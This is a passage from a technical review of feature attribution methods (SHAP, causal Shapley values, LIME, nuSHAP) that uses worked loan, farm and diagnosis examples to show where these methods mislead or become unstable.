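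A model trained on two nearly identical features may rely on either, and which one can depend on chance. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that no ranking of such features can at once reflect the individual model, stay the same after retraining and put every feature in order. A lender could therefore retrain on the same data and get the opposite answer about whether its model relies on a protected attribute or a proxy. They also proved that conditional SHAP does not solve the problem when the features have equal causal effects. They propose averaging attributions over many models and reporting ties.

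Stating the question precisely helps only partly. The interventional rows of the table correctly show an auditor which column the formula uses, but no row can show how much of the score is due to sex, because that depends on whether sex influences the job code or the two merely occur together. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) similarly argue in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that nobody can establish whether a model's reasoning is fair from observed data without causal assumptions.

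### Attributions that use causal knowledge

*Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) lets the analyst supply some of those assumptions. If she believes that sex influences the job code, she keeps only the orders of arrival in which sex comes first. Sex then gets the credit for the information the two features share. The method gives up the symmetry axiom, which would split that credit equally.

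In the example, three orders remain: A–B–C, B–A–C and B–C–A. C never adds anything, so it gets zero. If the three orders count equally, as they do in Frye and colleagues' standard formula, A gets 8 points and B gets 4, because A comes after B in two of the three. Removing the credit for a copy therefore does not by itself remove the copy's effect on the other features. Kumar and colleagues write that A and B would return to the values they had before C was added, which were 6 each, but this would require giving the order A–B–C half of the total weight.

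Causal order can greatly change Shapley values on real data. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network on census records to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. They placed age, sex, race and native country before features such as education, marital status and occupation in the causal order. With ordinary conditional values, averaged over many people, sex had a fairly small share. With the causal order, it had the largest share of any feature, about 3 per cent of the model's accuracy. This figure includes what sex helps to predict about a person's marriage, occupation and working hours, so it does not measure how directly the model uses sex.

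Suppose a university admits fewer women only because more of them apply to competitive departments, and an auditor considers that a fair reason for the gap. She can use the opposite order, putting department before sex, to see whether sex adds anything. Frye and colleagues tried this on two simulated universities. The first admitted 62 per cent of men and 38 per cent of women, but the gap came entirely from the choice of department, and sex got an attribution of about zero. In the second, unrecorded referrals also favoured men. The admission rates were almost the same, at 64 and 36 per cent, but the attribution for sex showed the extra advantage.

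These results are only as good as the causal assumptions. Kumar and colleagues consider the method's sensitivity to these assumptions a serious limitation. Frye and colleagues accept it as a tradeoff for flexibility, and advise users to have an expert verify the assumptions first.

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020) give an example of how fragile asymmetric Shapley values can be. A model outputs 1 if exactly one of two independent yes-or-no features is "yes", and 0 otherwise. When the output is 1, each feature ordinarily gets an attribution of one quarter. If the analyst declares that the first feature causally precedes the second, the first gets zero and the second gets one half, even if the causal link between them has zero strength.

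Heskes and colleagues therefore keep all the orders and change the value function instead:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\big]$$

This function looks like the interventional one, and Janzing and colleagues use the same notation, but their intervention changes only a number entered into the model. Here, someone changes the feature in the real world, which also changes whatever that feature affects, as a change of season changes the temperature.

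Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from temperature, adding 100 for each degree, and ignores the season. The average temperature is 10°C over the year, 4°C in winter and 11°C in autumn. On a day at 13°C the prediction is 300 rentals above average, whatever the season, but the methods divide those 300 differently:

| Method | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
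|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | +300 | 0 | +300 |
| Causal | −300 | +600 | +50 | +250 |
| Asymmetric causal, season first | −600 | +900 | +100 | +200 |

The interventional attributions are the same on both days and correctly show that the model uses only temperature. The causal attributions also reflect how unusual 13°C is in winter. Heskes and colleagues' method can split each causal attribution into a direct effect, from the feature's own place in the formula, and an indirect effect through other features. Here the season has only an indirect effect.

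Conditional attributions would match the causal row in this example, but not if the roles were reversed. If a model predicts hotel bookings from the season alone, a conditional value function credits temperature because temperature helps predict the season. A causal value function gives temperature an attribution of zero because warming the air would not change the season.

An analyst can therefore use the causal version to answer a clear question, but only with enough causal knowledge to specify it. The software described in *shapr* (2025) requires users to supply at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal Shapley values, they must also state which groups of features are confounded, meaning that a hidden common cause affects them. Few lenders could do this with confidence for the hundreds of features in a credit file. Researchers have continued to add variants, and *Feature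 Attribution in Directed Acyclic Graphs Using Edge Intervention* (2026) describes some that assign credit to the arrows of a causal diagram.

### Additivity and the claim to uniqueness

If all the features are independent, the conditional and interventional functions agree and there are no proxies. Even then, Kumar and colleagues have an objection, which concerns additivity, the axiom about combined games. The Shapley value is unique only because of this axiom, which Osborne and Rubinstein call "not nearly so innocent as the other two" in their game theory textbook.

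Without additivity, the other axioms would also allow a cruder rule that gives zero to features that never contribute and divides the total equally among the rest. In the earlier loan example, this rule would give income and credit history 20 points each, instead of 15 and 25. In a linear model, it would ignore the size of the coefficients, so a feature that moved the score by a tenth of a point would get as much credit as one that moved it by 30 points. Additivity rules this out, which makes Shapley values informative about models that add up the effects of their features.

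Kumar and colleagues argue that Shapley values are just as crude for models that multiply features. One example is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1x_2$, where the two features are independent and have averages of zero. When $x_1=10$ and $x_2=0.1$, the output is 1. If only one feature is known, the expected output is its value times the other's average, which is zero. Neither feature changes the expected output alone, so each gets a Shapley value of 0.5, even though $x_1$ is a hundred times $x_2$.

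Raising the first feature by 1 would increase the output from 1 to 1.1, while raising the second by 1 would increase it to 11. The equal attributions don't reflect this difference. They do correctly reflect that the two features are equally necessary to the output, since resetting either to its average of zero would reduce the output to zero.

The equal split also depends on the averages. If both features had an average of 1, the attributions for the same case would be +4.95 and −4.95. They would sum to zero because the output of 1 would equal the average output. In either example, an analyst who saw only the two attributions could not tell that the model multiplies the features. This part of the objection applies to any value function, since one number per feature cannot show how features work together.

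Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity, which they call linearity, because it preserves any linear structure in a model. If a forest's prediction is the average of its trees' predictions, its attributions should be the average of the trees' attributions. But they argue that the uniqueness theorem proves less than people suppose, because its axioms apply to the value function $v$, not to the model $f$. The theorem picks out one way to divide the payoffs in $v$, but does not determine how to construct $v$ from $f$. The same model can therefore have different Shapley values depending on the choice of $v$.

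They also found a gap in Lundberg and Lee's proof, which treated symmetry as redundant. Suppose a model multiplies three yes-or-no features, "yes" is rare, and all three are "yes" for the input being explained. A rule that always adds the features in the same order gives nearly all the credit to the last one. This rule satisfies local accuracy, missingness and consistency, but the credits it assigns are not Shapley values. Shapley values are therefore the unique solution only if symmetry is also required, and symmetry is the axiom that Frye and colleagues chose to give up.

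Sundararajan and Najmi propose Baseline Shapley, which replaces unknown features with values from a single reference case. They prove that it is the only method to satisfy a set of conditions on the model itself. One condition is that if the output never falls when a feature rises, raising that feature must not lower its attribution. A rival method, Integrated Gradients, adds up the model's slope along a straight line from the reference case to the case being explained. It is likewise the only method to satisfy a slightly different set of conditions.

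Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients can disagree even on a simple formula. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$ with $x_1=5$, $x_2=1$ and a reference of zero, Baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36. The Integrated Gradients values have the same 5-to-1 ratio as the inputs because proportionality is one of the conditions for that method.

Janzing and colleagues show that an attribution method can seem to violate an axiom because the question it is meant to answer is vague. Sundararajan and Najmi had objected that when a model adds two features, equal values can get unequal attributions. Suppose both features are 2 in one case, but their averages are 1.5 and 1.9. The interventional attributions are then 0.5 and 0.1. Janzing and colleagues find this sensible because the question is why the output differs from its average, and the first feature is further from its own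 average. Sarpong and Commey make the more general point that asking which attribution is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. They offer a ten-item checklist to help studies report these choices.

### Why this result rather than that one?

Kumar and colleagues then consider what people want from an explanation. They rely on Tim Miller's 2019 review of research on how people explain things to one another. Miller found that people explain why one thing happened rather than another. For example, a rejected loan applicant may want to know why the lender refused her rather than approved her, or why it approved her neighbour but not her.

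SHAP compares a prediction with the average prediction, which may not be the comparison anyone had in mind. If a model outputs 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, and approves 60 per cent of applicants, the average is 0.6, an outcome no applicant can receive. The analyst can fix this by using approved applicants as the background data, so that SHAP compares each applicant with people who were approved.

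How SHAP divides that difference among the features is harder to defend. Each marginal contribution contrasts the model's output with and without a feature, and SHAP averages these contrasts over every possible set of other features. People are more selective about which contrasts they consider when explaining an outcome. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. Asked why a beetle with both mutations has long wings, people tend to cite the temperature. At another temperature, its wings would be normal, whereas removing either mutation alone would change nothing.

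If the reference is a beetle at another temperature with neither mutation, the Shapley values are two-thirds for temperature and one-sixth for each mutation. These are the same proportions as the 8, 2 and 2 points in the copied-feature example, but they are easier to justify here. A beetle can have one mutation without the other, so each mutation makes a difference in some possible beetles, whereas B and C can never differ in a real applicant.

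Temperature also ranks first, as people would expect. But someone who wants to know which single change would have prevented long wings still can't rely on the scores, because the mutations' positive scores wrongly suggest that removing either one would help. A better reference therefore answers the objection for people who want to divide up a whole difference, but not for those who want one particular contrast.

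### Why an attribution is not advice

Kumar and colleagues show that attributions can mislead people about what to change even when there is only one feature. Let the score be $f(x)=2-(x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The average score is 0, so a person at $x=1$, who scores 2, gets an attribution of +2 for her value of $x$. This is the highest possible score, and raising $x$ to 2 would reduce her score to 1. But she may think a higher value would help more, because she knows that her $x$ is above average and that it helped her.

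The attribution correctly measures how her score compares with the average, but it contains no information about the slope. The model $f(x)=2x$ also has an average of 0 and gives her a score of 2, so her attribution is again +2, but in that model raising $x$ to 2 would double her score. Someone who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart. An attribution of zero doesn't reveal the slope either, since a person at $x=0$ gets zero under $f(x)=2x$ even though each unit of $x$ adds 2 points to the score.

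In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a general result of this kind for every method that, like SHAP, has local accuracy and, when the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, bases each attribution only on that feature's function. For reasonably flexible models such as neural networks, no way of reading these attributions can guarantee better than random guessing about whether raising a feature will raise the output. The attribution combines the model's behavior near the applicant with its behavior elsewhere, so the behavior elsewhere can hide whether the output rises or falls near the applicant.

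The theorem concerns the worst case, but Bilodeau and colleagues also found that such methods can fail on average, both in theory for a family of polynomial models and in tests on eight standard datasets. Linear models are an exception, which helps to explain why interventional attributions did so well in the loan experiment by Chen, Janizek and colleagues. They used a logistic regression and measured the change in the log odds of default. Each feature contributes separately to the log odds in that model, so an interventional attribution is exactly the effect of resetting the feature to its average.

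A better reference case can also make attributions somewhat more useful for advice. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest choosing one that matches the applicant on everything she cannot change, such as age. Those features then get zero attribution, and only features she can change, such as whether she has a high school diploma, can receive any. Kumar and colleagues reply that even then an attribution does not correspond to an action, because SHAP averages the effect of changing one feature alone with other contributions. In the earlier loan example, replacing only the applicant's income would lower her score by 20 points, from 90 to 70. Income's attribution is 15, because SHAP averages those 20 points with the 10 that income adds when her credit history is unknown.

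Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question exactly and then running the model many times to answer it. For the person at $x=1$ in the first model, two runs give a score of 1.75 at both $x=0.5$ and $x=1.5$, so neither change would help. With many features, there are far more combinations to try, and someone must still decide which ones a real person could achieve.

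## Proofs that an attribution can miss what a prediction depends on

Medical researchers have taken an attribution of zero to mean that the feature made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials by Liu and colleagues, who concluded from Shapley values close to zero that some eligibility rules had no effect on the trials' survival results. If so, a trial could drop those rules and admit more patients.

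A feature can have a Shapley value of exactly zero and still determine the model's output. Xuanxiang Huang, Joao Marques-Silva and colleagues have published a series of counterexamples, starting with *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023). They calculate the Shapley values exactly, which rules out sampling error. They also treat the features as independent, so neither proxies nor the choice between conditional and interventional value functions can explain the results.

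### A feature that settles the output and scores zero

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) give an example in *The Explanation Game* with two features, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each of which is 0 or 1. The example can be read as a model that predicts a farmer's profit in units of $100,000. If $x_1=1$, she has a contract that pays her a fixed sum whatever the harvest, and if $x_2=1$, the weather is good. With the contract, the predicted profit is 1 in any weather. Without it, the predicted profit is 3/2 in good weather and −1/2 in bad weather.

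All four combinations are equally likely, and the farmer in question has both the contract and good weather. Her predicted profit is 1, and the contract guarantees it. SHAP needs four values:

- With neither feature known, the average output is (−1/2 + 3/2 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3/4.
- With only the contract known, it is 1.
- With only the good weather known, it is (3/2 + 1)/2 = 5/4.
- With both known, it is 1.

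| Order | Contract adds | Good weather adds |
|---|---|---|
| Contract first | 1 − 3/4 = +1/4 | 1 − 1 = 0 |
| Weather first | 1 − 5/4 = −1/4 | 5/4 − 3/4 = +1/2 |
| Average | 0 | +1/4 |

The contract's two contributions cancel. It raises the expected profit when the weather is unknown, because it removes the risk of a loss, but lowers it once the weather is known to be good, because it rules out the profit of 3/2. The attribution therefore credits the good weather with the whole gap of 1/4 between this farmer's prediction and the average, although bad weather would have left her prediction unchanged.

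The gap can be arbitrarily large. In the general version, the outputs without the contract are $1-6\alpha$ in bad weather and $1+2\alpha$ in good, for any $\alpha$ other than zero. The contract's attribution is still zero, and the weather's is $\alpha$. With $\alpha=100$, the weather's attribution is therefore 100, although the prediction is still 1. The predictions for farmers without a contract determine this result, and Marques-Silva and colleagues trace the problem to averaging over parts of the model that have no bearing on the case.

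Comparing the farmer with a single reference case does not reliably help. If the reference is a farmer with no contract and bad weather, the contract gets 1/2 and the weather gets 1. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) mentions initial experiments in which single references caused such problems more often than averages did.

### Features that guarantee a prediction

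These critics judge attributions by a standard from logic. Marques-Silva and Huang (2023), in *Explainability is NOT a Game*, describe an "abductive explanation" as a set of features that is sufficient for the prediction. If the features in the set $X$ keep the values $v_i$ they have in the case at hand, the output stays the same whatever happens to the others:

$$\forall x:\ \Big(\bigwedge_{i\in X}x_i=v_i\Big)\rightarrow f(x)=f(v)$$

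The set must also be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise. The farmer's only such set contains just the contract, so the weather is irrelevant. A case can have several such sets. For the beetle with two mutations in the previous section, the right temperature and either mutation together guarantee long wings, so all three features are relevant.

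Huang and Marques-Silva proved that if a set of feature changes alters a prediction, and every change is needed, then none of the changed features is irrelevant.

To check whether a set of fixed features guarantees a prediction, software searches for an input that matches the case on those features but for which the model gives a different output. If it can prove that none exists, the guarantee holds. Marques-Silva (2026), in *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, rates this check as fast for decision trees, and as theoretically hard but workable for random forests and boosted trees. As of 2022, it was impractical for neural networks.

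The guarantee has to hold for every combination of feature values, including combinations no real person could have. A feature can therefore count as relevant only because of the model's outputs for those impossible combinations, the same outputs that made SHAP easy to manipulate.

### From two features to published models

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no output. The proof doesn't show how common such models are.

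Huang and Marques-Silva therefore examined two published decision trees. In a diagnostic tree with nine features, at least one irrelevant feature had a larger attribution, ignoring signs, than a relevant one in 151 of the 768 possible cases (19.7 per cent). The same happened in 82 of 486 cases for a tree that sorts fruit into ripe and unripe. In five further models they built from public datasets, the share of such cases ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent.

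These figures include misplaced pairs anywhere in the ranking, so the top feature may still be relevant. For the two trees, they also give every possible combination of symptoms or traits the same weight, however rare, so 19.7 per cent is not the share of real patients affected.

One case from the diagnostic tree illustrates such a misplaced pair. The patient is over five, lives in a rural area, and has neither vomiting nor petechiae, which are tiny bleeds under the skin. The tree gives a positive result. Being over five guarantees that result when combined with either the rural address or the absence of vomiting, so petechiae are irrelevant. The attributions are 0.357 for age, −0.143 for petechiae, and 0.045 each for the address and vomiting, so petechiae have a larger attribution in absolute value than either of those two relevant features.

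The tree gives a positive result to anyone who has petechiae, so their absence makes that result less likely than average. SHAP therefore counts their absence as evidence against the patient's positive result, though the other features outweighed it. A doctor might well want to know this, even though having petechiae would not have changed the result.

Trees jump between a few fixed outputs, but many models change smoothly. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore gives an example with no jumps, in which a small change in the inputs can produce only a limited change in the output. The model has two features that take any value from 0 to 2. Its output equals $x_1$ plus a correction that depends on both features and vanishes when $x_1=1$. At the point (1, 1), changing $x_2$ alone does nothing, while any change in $x_1$ changes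 the output. With the model's one adjustable constant set to 1/4, the four averages are again 3/4, 1, 5/4 and 1, so the attributions are again 0 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for $x_2$.

### The proposed repair

Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the value function:

$$v(S)=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if fixing the features in } S \text{ guarantees the prediction}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

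For the farmer, the four values become 0 with nothing fixed, 1 with the contract fixed, 0 with the weather fixed and 1 with both fixed. The contract therefore gets a score of 1 and the weather gets 0. Under this value function, a feature's score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. The idea resembles a measure of voting power that Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954, which credits a voter for each coalition that she turns from losing to winning.

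The repaired attributions always add up to 1 instead of the gap between the prediction and the average prediction, and they are never negative, so they do not show which way a feature pushed the output or how far. If a linear credit score depends on 100 features, only fixing all 100 guarantees the exact score, so each feature gets 1/100 whatever its coefficient. Ordinary Shapley values avoid this equal split. The user can set a tolerance so that small changes in the credit score do not count, but the attributions then depend on that tolerance. The repair suits decisions such as approve or refuse better than numerical scores.

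Checking whether a set of features guarantees a complex model's output takes too long to repeat for thousands of sets. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore wrote a program called nuSHAP, which checks each set against a sample of cases. A set passes if every sampled case that matches it has the same output as the case being explained. The researchers acknowledge that the result is rigorous for the sample but may not reflect the whole model. A set can also pass because hardly any sampled cases match it, and this risk is greater when there are many features. For handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image, nuSHAP used about 2,900 sampled images.

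They compared nuSHAP with the SHAP software on 11 datasets, using several kinds of model and the same sampled cases for both programs. They explained 50 cases per dataset, or 20 for the digit images. They concluded that there was "essentially no correlation" between the two sets of results, but their figures do not support such a broad claim.

The figures show rank-biased overlap, which compares two rankings by the share of features they have in common in the top one, top two and so on, here down to the top five. The overlap in the top one has a weight of 1/2, the overlap in the top two has 1/4, and each further step has half the weight of the one before. The table ranks features by absolute SHAP value, which makes the comparison fairer because nuSHAP scores are never negative. The last column gives the average overlap between two random rankings.

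| Dataset | Features | Mean overlap | Lowest to highest | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iris | 4 | 0.84 | 0.27–0.94 | 0.41 |
| mux6 | 6 | 0.69 | 0.32–0.95 | 0.30 |
| corral | 6 | 0.50 | 0.12–0.97 | 0.30 |
| adult | 14 | 0.31 | 0.05–0.88 | 0.13 |
| connect_4 | 42 | 0.19 | 0.00–0.77 | 0.04 |
| spectf | 44 | 0.19 | 0.00–0.91 | 0.04 |
| spambase | 57 | 0.42 | 0.05–0.94 | 0.03 |
| coil2000 | 85 | 0.08 | 0.00–0.69 | 0.02 |
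| clean1 | 166 | 0.17 | 0.00–0.88 | 0.01 |
| dna | 180 | 0.43 | 0.03–0.88 | 0.01 |
| MNIST (digits) | 784 | 0.00 | 0.00–0.06 | 0.00 |

The phrase "essentially no correlation" is accurate for the digit images and nearly so for coil2000. On iris and mux6 the two programs largely agree, and on spambase and dna the overlap is modest but far above chance. The overlap cannot reach 1, though Marques-Silva and colleagues find it surprising that it never does, because these weights add up to only 0.97 for five places and 0.94 for four. The best cases in corral and iris reach those limits.

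SHAP and nuSHAP still disagree in many cases, often about the top features. But the disagreement shows an error in SHAP only if relevance is the right standard. Létoffé and colleagues assume that standard in their terminology, calling a SHAP score "misleading" when it does not comply with relevance.

### Whether SHAP answers a different question

There appears to be no published reply devoted to these counterexamples. Huang and Marques-Silva do respond to comments on their earlier papers, including the comment that SHAP and relevance may measure different things.

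In a linear model, such as $f(x)=2x$ in the previous section, SHAP gives zero to a feature at its average value even though the feature is relevant. That zero is correct for what SHAP measures, since an average value explains none of the difference between a score and the average score.

The attributions in the farm example can be defended in the same way. The contract raises the expected profit by 1/4 when the weather is unknown and lowers it by 1/4 when the weather is good, so zero is a fair average. The weather matters to the model because it determines the profit of every farmer without a contract. The dummy axiom does not require the weather's attribution to be zero, because the weather adds 1/2 when it comes first.

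Huang and Marques-Silva reply that it would "mystify" them if any meaning given to such numbers could stop them from misleading people. They also point out that earlier advocates had promised more. In 2010, Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko wrote that Shapley-based contributions would reflect any effect the features might have on a classifier's output. The counterexamples disprove this if "effect" has its everyday meaning.

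The objection therefore shows that SHAP's arithmetic is sound, but most people would still misread the result. A farmer who learns that good weather contributed $25,000 to her predicted profit will assume that bad weather would have reduced the prediction, when it would not have. Scores close to zero are also not enough on their own to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion about enrolment rules, since effects in opposite directions may have cancelled out.

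Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* offers a more general defence. It criticizes "explainability perfectionism", the view that people should not rely on these methods until someone has perfectly defined what they measure. The article accepts many of the criticisms, but mostly as guidance for research. Its argument is a reasonable case for using SHAP to find leads that an analyst will then check, but it doesn't justify treating a zero score as proof that a prediction doesn't depend on a feature. Marques-Silva has not softened his position, and in his July 2026 talk he called rigorous explanation with LIME or SHAP "a myth".

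### When an attribution is no better than a guess

The farm example uses a single model built to make a point, whereas the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues in the previous section covers whole classes of models. The theorem applies to interventional SHAP, but to conditional SHAP only when the features are independent. Unlike Caraker and colleagues' impossibility result, it does not depend on near-identical features.

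Besides its conditions on the attribution method, the proof makes two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary continuously in a neighbourhood of the case, and some of the background data must lie outside that neighbourhood. The class of possible models must include functions that have any chosen shape near the case and are made of straight pieces elsewhere. Ordinary neural networks meet this second condition if they are reasonably large.

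Under these assumptions, for any behaviour near the case and any number, some model in the class has that behaviour and receives that number as its attribution. This is easiest to see in a model that uses only one feature. Local accuracy requires the attribution to equal the output minus the average output. One can leave the model's curve unchanged near the applicant and raise or lower it elsewhere until the average gives the desired attribution, so one can't infer anything about the curve near her from the attribution.

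"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Suppose an analyst uses an attribution to decide whether a higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Let $p$ be her chance of being right in the worst case among all the models in which it would raise the score, and $q$ the same for all those in which it would lower it. If she tosses a coin, $p$ and $q$ are both 1/2. If she always answers "raise", $p$ is 1 and $q$ is 0. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for every possible rule based on the attribution,

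$$p+q\le 1$$

so no rule can guarantee more than a coin toss does. This is a limit on guarantees across a whole class of models, and it does not mean that an analyst will be wrong half the time about the model on her desk.

Bilodeau and colleagues studied the average case using models of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. At $x=1$, with suitable background data, the attribution and the slope had opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

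They then tested neural networks on five tabular datasets, one of them about credit approval, and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 cases. They asked whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output more, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. To find the true answers, they moved the feature by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and ran the network at 20 points.

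SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to guessing in almost every test. LIME and two methods based on the model's slope did much better on some of the tabular tasks, probably because the questions were about small changes and these methods use only the model's behaviour near the case. LIME sampled from a narrow region around each case, so its results may not carry over to other settings. On images, no method did much better than guessing. The experiments did not include boosted trees, which many credit models use, so they are only indirect evidence about those models.

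The theorem as stated does not cover yes-or-no features, such as an enrolment rule that a trial either applies or drops. Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof would extend to features with more than a few distinct values. The farm example does cover yes-or-no features, because it has two of them and the decisive one gets an attribution of zero.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on the exact question. For the farmer, two runs are enough to show that the prediction is still 1 with bad weather and becomes 3/2 without the contract.

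A feature with many possible values needs more runs, and Bilodeau and colleagues worked out how many. Suppose the analyst wants to know whether the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$ when the feature moves within a range $\delta$, and suppose the model's slope is never steeper than $L$. She tries $n$ random values in that range and looks for a change. If the output does not depend on the feature, she will never raise a false alarm. If it does, her chance of missing this is at most

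$$\left(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With a slope limit of 1, a range of 0.05 and a change of 0.01, this comes to $0.6^n$, which is below 8 per cent after five runs. The number of runs needed rises exponentially when several features can change together. For ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark on an X-ray, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a better than 90 per cent chance of detection requires roughly 20,000 runs.

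The formula requires a limit on the slope, which boosted trees lack because their output jumps at thresholds. Testing random incomes could miss a jump that affects only a narrow band. But a lender can read the income thresholds from its own trees and run the model once for each interval between them, keeping the applicant's other features fixed. This will find every score that a change in her income alone could produce.

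## Explanations that change with random seeds and settings

The farm example has one correct set of Shapley values, so anyone who repeats the arithmetic will get the same numbers. In practice, two people who explain the same prediction with LIME or SHAP often get different numbers. The cause can be random sampling, a software setting, or the way someone prepared the data. Rerunning the software with the same settings and data reveals only the effect of sampling. Knab and colleagues also count changes after retraining or small changes in the input as instability. They point out that a user who sees an explanation change may not know which of these caused it.

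### Why two LIME runs can disagree

LIME draws new perturbed inputs on every run. In the loan example with two features, the applicant scores 90. She would score 70 with only her income replaced, 60 with only her credit history replaced, and 50 with both replaced. Suppose a run draws only three inputs, which score 90, 70 and 50. Replacing income lowers the score by 20 points, and then replacing credit history lowers it by another 20, so the fitted line attributes 20 points to each feature. If a run instead draws inputs that score 90, 60 and 50, the fitted line attributes 30 points to credit history and 10 to income.

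Real runs use thousands of perturbed inputs, which makes the differences between runs smaller. But with many features, these inputs still cover only a small share of the possible combinations, and the replacement values are often random too. If two features have similar coefficients, a small change can swap their ranks. LIME usually reports only a few features, so one near the cut-off can appear in one explanation and be missing from the next.

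Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, proposed two measures calculated by running LIME several times on the same case. One of them, the Variables Stability Index, is the share of selected features that two runs have in common, averaged over all pairs of runs. Suppose a user runs LIME three times, and it selects three features each time. Two runs select income, credit history and debts, and the third selects income, credit history and age. The pairs share 3/3, 2/3 and 2/3 of their features, so the index is about 78 on a scale from 0 to 100.

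The Coefficients Stability Index compares the sizes of each feature's coefficients across runs. It puts a 95 per cent confidence interval around each coefficient and counts how many pairs of intervals overlap. This test is lenient because, if the formula for the intervals is right, two of them from independent runs will overlap about 99 per cent of the time, however wide they are. A high score therefore means that the coefficients vary no more than the formula predicts, which can still be a lot.

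Visani and colleagues, most of whom worked at the credit-information company CRIF, tried the indices on 56,311 loan records from several Italian institutions. They ran LIME ten times on a gradient-boosted model's prediction for one reliable borrower, keeping seven of the model's 20 features each time. With well-chosen settings the runs agreed, and the main reasons for the prediction were a good credit bureau score and no missed instalments in the past year. When the neighbourhood width and the penalty on large coefficients were poorly chosen, the runs gave different explanations. The indices took 10 to 12 seconds to calculate on a laptop, so a lender could easily run this check on important cases.

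### How width and bins alter LIME's coefficients

Using more perturbed inputs reduces the differences between runs but does not reduce the effect of the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, calculated the values that LIME's coefficients approach as the number of perturbed inputs grows. They assumed that the model being explained is linear, which lets readers compare LIME's coefficients with the model's own.

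By default, LIME divides each numerical feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. A one in its row of ones and zeros then means that a perturbed input falls in the same bin as the applicant. If the model adds $a_j$ points for each unit of feature $j$, Garreau and von Luxburg's formula for LIME's coefficient amounts to

$$\beta_j=a_j\,(m_{\text{in}}-m_{\text{out}})$$

Here $m_{\text{in}}$ is the feature's average value among perturbed inputs inside the applicant's bin, and $m_{\text{out}}$ is its average among those outside it. Both averages use LIME's closeness weights, so they depend on the neighbourhood width.

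Suppose each extra $1,000 of income adds half a point to a score. The average income is $45,000, and an applicant earns $32,000, in a bin that runs from $30,000 to $40,000. The averages might then come out as follows:

| Neighbourhood | Average income inside her bin | Average income outside it | LIME's coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | $34,000 | $29,000 | +2.5 |
| Medium | $35,000 | $35,000 | 0 |
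| Wide | $35,000 | $47,000 | −6 |

In a narrow neighbourhood, most of the weight outside her bin falls on incomes just below $30,000, so her bin compares well. A wider neighbourhood gives higher incomes more weight, and her bin compares badly. At some width in between, the lower and higher incomes balance out and income disappears from the explanation. The model doesn't change, and a higher income would always raise her score.

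Garreau and von Luxburg showed in a test that changing LIME's kernel width can hide a feature's effect. Their model added 10 for each unit of one feature, subtracted 10 for each unit of another, and did not use eight others. With a width of 1 and 10,000 perturbed inputs, LIME correctly gave the eight unused features coefficients near zero, but it gave the two equally strong features coefficients of about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the −4.1 became zero. The random error in these coefficients shrinks with the square root of the number of perturbed inputs, so with a large number of them LIME would return the false zero consistently.

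Their analysis measured distance slightly differently from LIME's software, but *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020), a follow-up that stays close to the default code, also found that coefficients can cancel out at certain widths.

In *s-LIME*, Gaudel and colleagues (2022) varied LIME's kernel width for a random forest trained on wine data. Raising it from the default of 0.75 to 100 changed the order of the features, and lowering it to 0.1 reduced every coefficient to zero. At so small a width, only perturbed inputs in the same bins as the original case carry weight. These inputs are all encoded as identical rows of ones, so there is no variation for LIME's linear model to fit.

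There is no agreed way to choose LIME's kernel width. *OptiLIME* (2020), by Visani and two colleagues, looks for the width that gives the most stable explanations while keeping LIME's simple model a good enough fit to the complex one. Users still have to decide how good that fit must be, and a width that suits one prediction may not suit another.

LIME also works poorly with many features. When Visani and colleagues explained a credit model with 100 features, almost all the coefficients were small and similar. With that many features, every perturbed input is about equally far from the borrower, so the closeness weights no longer separate near cases from distant ones. *Causal Explanations of Process Monitor Predictions* (2026) applied the Variables Stability Index to models that monitor business processes and found LIME less stable on longer sequences of events. The correlation between length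 and stability was −0.66 for a neural network but only −0.16 for boosted trees.

### Sampling error and background data in SHAP

With the same background data, TreeSHAP gives the same values on every run, while KernelSHAP's values vary because it usually samples the subsets of features. In *Improving KernelSHAP*, Covert and Lee (2020) ran it 250 times on one prediction about a person's income and compared the results with values from a much longer calculation. Almost all of the error was random scatter rather than consistent bias.

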